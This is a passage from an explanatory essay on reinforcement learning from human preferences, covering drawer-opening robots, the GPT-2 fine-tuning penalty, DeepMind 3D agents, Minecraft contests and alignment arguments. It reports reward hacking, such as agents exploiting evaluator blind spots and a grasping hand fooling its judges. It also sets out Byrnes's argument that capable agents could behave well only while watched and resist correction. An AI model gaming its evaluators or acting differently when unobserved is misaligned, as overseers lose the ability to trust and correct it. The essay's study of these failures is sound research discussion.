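The small weight reflects how much more the researchers worried about false successes than missed ones. It also lets an evaluator that always answers "not finished" score 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. The search rarely recovers once it finds a wording that causes this, so Gumbsch and colleagues run it several times from different starting points. Agents trained with the improved instructions did consistently better than those trained with other vision-language evaluators, and the method also worked on a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot. But the policies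 learned from demonstrations as well as rewards. Better instructions also can't supply information missing from the picture, so they would probably not have helped the Stanford arm with its single camera.

### The wrong drawer

In the Stanford project and the nut task, anyone who measured true success would have noticed the problem. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a case where true success rises while the agent learns to fool its evaluator.

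A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The evaluator was Robometer, a published vision-language reward model that takes eight frames and the instruction and returns a probability of success. Luo and colleagues counted a *wrong-object failure* when the robot failed to open the middle drawer and pulled the upper one at least 20 millimetres further out. They measured this from the simulator's record, which Robometer did not have access to.

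As a control, they trained other policies on how far the middle drawer had actually opened, using the same starting policy, algorithm and amount of training. They also tried a second evaluator, RoboReward-8B. Later, they ran several of the trained policies on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table below. The simulation columns give the starting rates, then the changes in percentage points.

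| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | not tested | not tested |
| True opening of the drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on re-rendered frames | +14.1 | +1.9 | 18.3% | 10.8% |

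All five Robometer runs increased both successes and wrong-object failures. The control increased success at least as much and left the wrong-object rate nearly unchanged, so the evaluator's reward must have caused the difference. Three more runs of each kind gave similar results. On the real robot, the gap between Robometer and the control was 14.2 points, with a 95 percent interval from about 4 to 25, so the direction of the effect there is fairly clear but its size is uncertain.

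### Why the usual checks pass

Robometer generally scores successes above failures, which is probably what a prospective user would test. On the starting policy's runs, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85 percent of the time. But in 352 of the 424 failures the robot achieved little, and these are easy to recognise. Against wrong-object failures alone, the figure was 54 percent, barely better than chance. The scores reflected that the robot was opening a drawer but depended little on which one. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the top drawer, runs that had opened the middle one still scored higher.

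The evaluator doesn't have to prefer the wrong drawer for training to encourage it. In a standard model of training that penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, the new probability of a run is proportional to

(old probability) × exp(r / β)

Here r is the run's score, and β sets how strongly the penalty limits changes to the policy. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all runs. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all runs, so both become more common and runs in which little happened become less common. With β = 0.5, a run that scores 0.61 gets a weight of 3.4, while one that scores 0.18, about the average for the other failures, gets only 1.4.

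Applying this formula to the starting policy's own runs predicts a rise of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures. Over all eight Robometer runs, the actual increases were 10.0 and 10.2. The formula may have underestimated the rise in wrong-object failures because it only accounts for existing behaviour becoming more or less common, while training can also produce new behaviour.

Harder optimisation can also reduce success. In another set of experiments, training was limited to selecting among 24 fixed variations of a drawer policy. In one run with 64 test trials, successes fell from 12 to 4 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

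Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a check that anyone can run before training. The tester lets the starting policy act, labels and scores its runs, and sees whether the wrong-object failures score higher than the runs they would replace. This takes 120 to 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for training one policy, and a person could label them by watching videos. In a second task, a robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block and ignore a decoy. The rule predicted trouble in one of three arrangements of the cubes. In that arrangement, Robometer training raised the share of runs that stacked the decoy from 20 to 69 percent. In the other two, the share fell to zero. The check was right in all nine studies, and seven of its predictions were made before training.

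### Putting the other drawer back

The repair changes the pictures that Robometer scores. After each run, the program takes the simulator's record of the eight frames, moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to where it started, and redraws the frames. If the robot opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new pictures show the upper drawer in its original position and the middle one still shut, so nothing in them looks like success. The average score of wrong-object failures falls from 0.61 to 0.19, while the scores of successes hardly change.

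As the table shows, training on these pictures worked about as well as training on the drawer's true opening. In the cube arrangement where Robometer had gone wrong, training on the pictures eliminated decoy stacks and raised success from 19 to 82 percent. Redrawing the frames without moving the objects back did not help, so the improvement comes from resetting the objects. Withholding reward whenever another object moved did not work either. Nearly every successful run nudges another drawer slightly, and under that rule successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512.

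Luo and colleagues point out that the repair needs no labels but does need a simulator that records where every object is. Someone with that record could often write a reward for the task directly, as the researchers did for their control. The repair is more useful when success is hard to define but the objects the robot should leave alone are easy to list. The policies it produced also worked on the real robot, where re-rendering is impossible.

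It would not have fixed the grasping hand, which had no other object to put back. Robometer's pictures clearly showed which drawer was open, and a person would have noticed, so better evaluators would solve that problem. OpenAI's evaluators lacked the information to judge depth, so they needed a better picture of the grasping hand.

The drawer policies also started differently from the 2017 agents. The main starting policy had learned to open drawers by supervised training on demonstrations, and it already pulled the wrong drawer in 14 percent of its runs. Robometer's reward made this error more common. A policy that started from random movements would seldom open any drawer, so evaluators would have few chances to reward this error until the policy had learned much more.

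## From 2019: pretrained models, and what the experiments show without them

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano, started preference training from a much stronger pretrained model, GPT-2. This language model had learned to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of web pages. The researchers used human labels to train it to continue passages from books in a happy or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts.

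Evaluators read an opening and picked the best of four continuations. The reward model gives each continuation a single number, r, and predicts the choice with

P(first is best) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄))

This is the 2017 formula with four options instead of two. Offering four options saves time because the evaluator reads the opening only once. The reward model started as a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer, so it did not have to learn English from the labels.

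The two style tasks each used 5,000 labels, slightly fewer than a single Atari game used in 2017. Evaluators preferred the trained model's text to the original model's in 88 percent of comparisons for happy continuations and 86 percent for descriptive ones.

### Learned reward minus a penalty

The policy does not simply maximise r. For an opening x and a continuation y, it receives

R = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

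Here ρ is the original model, π is the policy in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If π makes a continuation 100 times as likely as ρ does, the penalty is β ln 100, or about 4.6β. The average of ln(π/ρ) over the policy's own output is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. In the happy-text task, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β to hold this divergence near 10. A continuation has 24 tokens, so the trained model typically gave each token it wrote about 1.5 times its original probability.

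The best policy under this objective is the original model reweighted by the exponentiated reward:

π\*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z

For a given opening, Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Luo and colleagues used the same rule to predict which drawer errors training would amplify. To see why it holds, solve the formula for r, which gives r = β log(π\*/ρ) + β log Z. Putting this into the average of R leaves

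average R = β log Z − β KL(π, π\*)

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same for complete runs of an agent, so the result is not specific to text.

Suppose the original model writes dull text 70 percent of the time and happy text 30 percent, with rewards of 0 and 1. One time in a million it writes gibberish, which the reward model mistakenly scores at 5. With a penalty weight of β = 0.5, the best policy writes happy text 75 percent of the time and gibberish less than 1 percent. With β = 0.25, it writes gibberish 97 percent of the time, and with no penalty it writes only gibberish. The penalty therefore protects against the reward model's overestimates only if it is large enough relative to them.

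Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without a penalty, using a program's score for positive sentiment as the reward. The policy produced strings of cheerful words that made no sense.

A language model also needs the penalty to keep its output varied. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains that without the penalty, even if the reward were perfect, the best policy would produce only the highest-scoring text, over and over. The paper interprets the original model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it, so some of the original variety survives. The 2017 agents had much less need of variety. A Pong agent, for example, needs only one reliable way of winning.

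The penalty preserves fluency even when the goal is bad. During one of Ziegler and colleagues' runs, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. Normally that would have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the model kept writing natural English. Ziegler and colleagues had told evaluators to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

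### What a random start leaves out

The 2017 agents had no original policy worth staying close to. A penalty for departing from uniformly random actions is, apart from a constant, the same as an entropy bonus like the one Christiano and colleagues gave their robots. The penalty has to stay small. Suppose a Pong agent chooses between up, down and staying still. If it is sure of its choice at every step, it diverges from random play by ln 3, or about 1.1 nats, per step, and by about 27 over a 25-step clip. A limit of 10 on that total, as in the happy-text task, would keep much of the paddle's movement random.

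A pretrained model gives evaluators sensible behaviour to compare from the start. GPT-2's first continuations were mostly readable, so evaluators could judge style from the first label, whereas the first 500 labels in each 2017 Atari run compared random play. Pretraining also reduces the need for exploration, because the original model already writes some happy continuations and training only has to make them more common. However, under the formula, a behaviour that the original model almost never produces needs an enormous reward to become common. The 2017 agents had to discover every behaviour themselves, but their training did not keep them close to their initial behaviour.

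Keeping the trained model close to the original can also make online feedback less important. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues collected labels only on the original model's text, and the results were about as good as with labels collected throughout training. In 2017, collecting all the labels early had produced endless Pong rallies. Summarization was harder, and for Reddit posts, evaluators preferred the model trained with online feedback in 64 or 71 percent of comparisons (the paper gives both figures). That difference could be due to chance, because repeating runs with human labels was too expensive.

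The explicit penalty may matter less than the starting point. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that the penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a certain distance. In the experiments it cites, the penalty increased predicted reward at a given distance but not true reward.

Pretraining did not prevent the evaluators' shortcuts from shaping the policy either. The summarising model mostly copied whole sentences, and evaluators preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96 percent of Reddit posts and 84 percent of news articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some evaluators looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy.

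### Apples at the edge of a cliff

Text differs from Atari in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of the prior. Two DeepMind studies from 2022 are closer to the original experiments because their agents act in simulated three-dimensional worlds. One agent had no human policy to imitate, while the other began by imitating people.

Matthew Rahtz, who had earlier rebuilt the 2017 system, worked on the first, *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022). The agent's task was to eat three apples without falling off the edge of an arena. Two apples lay in the open, and the third was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button.

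The agent depended on human data, although it did not copy anyone's actions. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena, and a network learned from their recordings to predict what the agent would see after any sequence of actions. The network served as a simulator in which the agent could fall off the edge harmlessly.

Contractors then spent 10 hours judging clips from the simulator. They drew a curve over each clip to show how good every moment was, rather than comparing clips. The first 500 clips showed random actions. For another 200, the program searched for actions with the highest or lowest predicted reward, so that people could correct the reward model's mistakes before the agent acted on them. The finished agent planned its route by trying random action sequences in the simulator and choosing the one with the highest predicted reward.

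The agent trained on human feedback ate two apples on average, compared with one for random movement and three for an agent trained on the true reward. But the agent trained on the true reward fell off the edge more than 900 times before learning to avoid it. In a second arena, the distance between two blocks controlled the reward signal, and an agent trained on that signal pushed the blocks apart instead of collecting apples. Only the agent trained on human feedback could do the task.

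Human feedback defined only part of the goal. The curves rewarded being close to an apple, so an agent that followed them perfectly would have stood beside one without eating it. Rahtz and colleagues therefore programmed a bonus for the moment an apple disappeared. They also tried simpler feedback, in which people marked moments as good, unsafe or neutral, but the agent trained on it barely managed one apple. Even though the simulator was built from human play, only about 10 of the 500 clips of random behaviour showed the agent eating an apple, so the evaluators had too little to judge and the reward model had almost no examples of success.

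### Five million marks in a playhouse

The other DeepMind study, *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), taught an agent in a simulated house to follow spoken-style instructions, such as putting a tissue roll in the bathtub, and to answer questions about what it saw. The researchers first trained the agent to imitate people who had carried out instructions for each other.

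Two episodes with different instructions are hard to compare, so evaluators watched one at a time and marked moments where the agent made progress or went wrong. A positive mark counts as a preference for the later moment over the earlier one, and a negative mark as the reverse. The reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula to learn a value U for the episode so far, and the reward for a step is the change in U. Picking up the right object raises U and dropping it lowers U, so repeating the two brings no net gain. This might remedy the "reward pits" of 2018, where agents could collect the same reward repeatedly.

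The agent continued to train by imitation throughout reinforcement learning. Training also included a KL penalty, but the researchers found that only the part of the policy that decided when to speak needed it.

In live five-minute sessions, people rated the agent successful 89 percent of the time. The paper reports this as both 92 and 93 percent of the human rate. The agent did better than agents trained by imitation alone, including one with more than twice as many parameters. On a test of placing one object next to another, performance stopped improving after about 700,000 updates of imitation training, and adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate. On a tower-building task, Abramson and colleagues repeated the cycle of collecting feedback and retraining, and the second version of the agent scored better than people.

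This took 5.1 million marks on about 365,000 episodes, roughly 900 times as many judgments as an Atari run. The agent had to handle thousands of differently worded requests, so the number of marks per task may be much lower than that total suggests. The study had no agent that learned from the marks without imitation, so it is unclear how much of the success depended on the prior.

### Caves, waterfalls and houses

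The MineRL BASALT contests of 2021 and 2022 set four tasks with no programmed reward in the building game Minecraft: finding a cave, making a waterfall, penning animals in a village and building a house in a village. The organisers supplied human demonstrations and asked people to compare pairs of videos of the finished agents. Contestants could use up to 10 hours of human feedback when the organisers retrained their agents.

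*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the third-placed team followed the 2018 method. The team ran out of time to collect human labels, so a program ranked human clips above the agent's, the agent's above random ones, and later moments above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these rankings with over 80 percent accuracy, but training on it did not visibly improve the agent, and the team submitted a version trained only by imitation. This result is weak evidence about labels from people, because a reward model can learn to recognise human play without learning what makes a good waterfall. None of the top teams used online human feedback.

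In 2022, contestants could start from VPT, a model pretrained on videos of people playing Minecraft. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes two teams that worked on learning from preferences with VPT. The scores below come from human comparisons and are averages over the four tasks.

| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Two expert humans | 2.43 and 2.17 |
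| Winning team: VPT, object detectors and hand-written scripts | 0.73 |
| Imitation baseline | −0.32 |
| KAIROS: imitation and preferences | −0.36 |
| KABasalt: imitation, then preferences | −0.38 |
| Random actions | −1.35 |

Preference learning did not beat plain imitation here, even though the agents could already find their way around. The test was hard for a new method because each team had at most four days on a single, fairly old graphics card for all four tasks, and KABasalt spent much of its effort making the software compatible. Still, a strong prior and a few hours of feedback were not enough by themselves.

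None of these 3D and Minecraft studies compared an agent first trained by imitation with one starting from random behaviour, using the same labels for both. So the evidence for learning from random behaviour still comes from Atari and simulated robots.

### Can labels teach a goal to an agent without human data?

Leike, Martic and Legg, who had worked on the 2017 experiments, made an optimistic case for reward modeling with three others in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. A reward model learns from people what the agent should achieve, and the agent learns how to achieve it through reinforcement learning. The agent can find solutions that no person would have demonstrated, and researchers can later replace the agent with a more capable one. The approach assumes that a reward model can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that judging an outcome is usually easier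 than producing it.

The 2017 results support both assumptions for simple tasks. People who could never have controlled a robot's joints taught it to walk and do backflips, starting from random movement. The paper correctly argues that if any acceptable behaviour exists, some reward function makes it optimal, but labels may not identify that function, and the paper warns that success isn't guaranteed. In 2018, new agents trained on finished reward models failed badly in three of nine games, which shows that the separation of "what" from "how" was incomplete.

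One objection is that the 2017 tasks were easy to judge, since most comparisons took a few seconds and people can readily see whether a backflip happened. Even so, the grasping hand fooled its evaluators using only trial and error. Rahtz and colleagues are optimistic about their method but accept that future systems may find ways of tampering that people cannot recognise. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposes that already trained agents should help people judge harder tasks, which implies that the 2017 method would not be enough for those tasks.

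Steven Byrnes (2025) raises a more fundamental objection, about the agents, in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, have predicted that future systems will learn mainly from their own experience. In their plan, a neural network would turn measurements such as a user's heart rate or exam results into a reward, and the user's feedback would correct it during training. This resembles the 2017 method, with measurements added. Byrnes agrees with their prediction but argues that the plan would produce agents indifferent to whether people live or die.

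Byrnes first argues that a language model picks up human kindness because it learns to write what people would write. An agent built by reinforcement learning, he says, can watch kind people and learn only facts about them. It has no reason to act the same way unless doing so brings reward, and nobody knows how to write a reward that makes an agent care about people for their own sake.

The second argument is about correction, in which developers train an agent, see what it does wrong, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to work until an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction. An agent with a goal its developers dislike would then behave well in front of them and pursue the goal when they could no longer stop it. Online feedback is a continuous version of this process and has the same weakness, because evaluators can mark down a bad behaviour only if the agent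 shows it to them.

The 2017 agents had no information about their evaluators and no way to avoid correction, so both sides would have expected online feedback to work. The results are good evidence that labels can teach a visible goal to an agent with no prior training, but hardly any evidence about an agent that can predict how people will react. More successes with weak agents wouldn't count against Byrnes either.

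Byrnes's confidence also goes well beyond the evidence, because the agents in question don't exist yet. A human prior is less protective than the first argument might suggest. GPT-2 had learned from human writing, but a sign error made it produce only what its evaluators most disliked. Byrnes acknowledges that ruthless behaviour has become somewhat more common as language models get more reinforcement learning.

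The missing comparison of two agents could test the first argument. Researchers could train one agent from human play and one from scratch, using labels that covered only the house, until both built Minecraft houses equally well. They could then check how often each agent damaged the village or attacked its inhabitants. If the agent with human data did much less harm, Byrnes would be right that the prior supplies something the labels do not. If both did equally little harm, human data would matter less than Byrnes thinks, at least for such agents.

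Researchers could test the second argument by telling the policy, but not the reward model, when the program is recording clips for evaluators. The predicted reward for an action would be the same either way, so an agent that looked only a few steps ahead would gain nothing by behaving differently. Researchers could repeat the test with increasingly capable planners and measure how well each predicts its evaluators' labels. If agents that predict the labels well start to behave better only while the program is recording, online feedback is failing in the way Byrnes describes. If they behave the same whether or not it is recording, the case for teaching goals through labels becomes much stronger than the 2017 experiments could make it.
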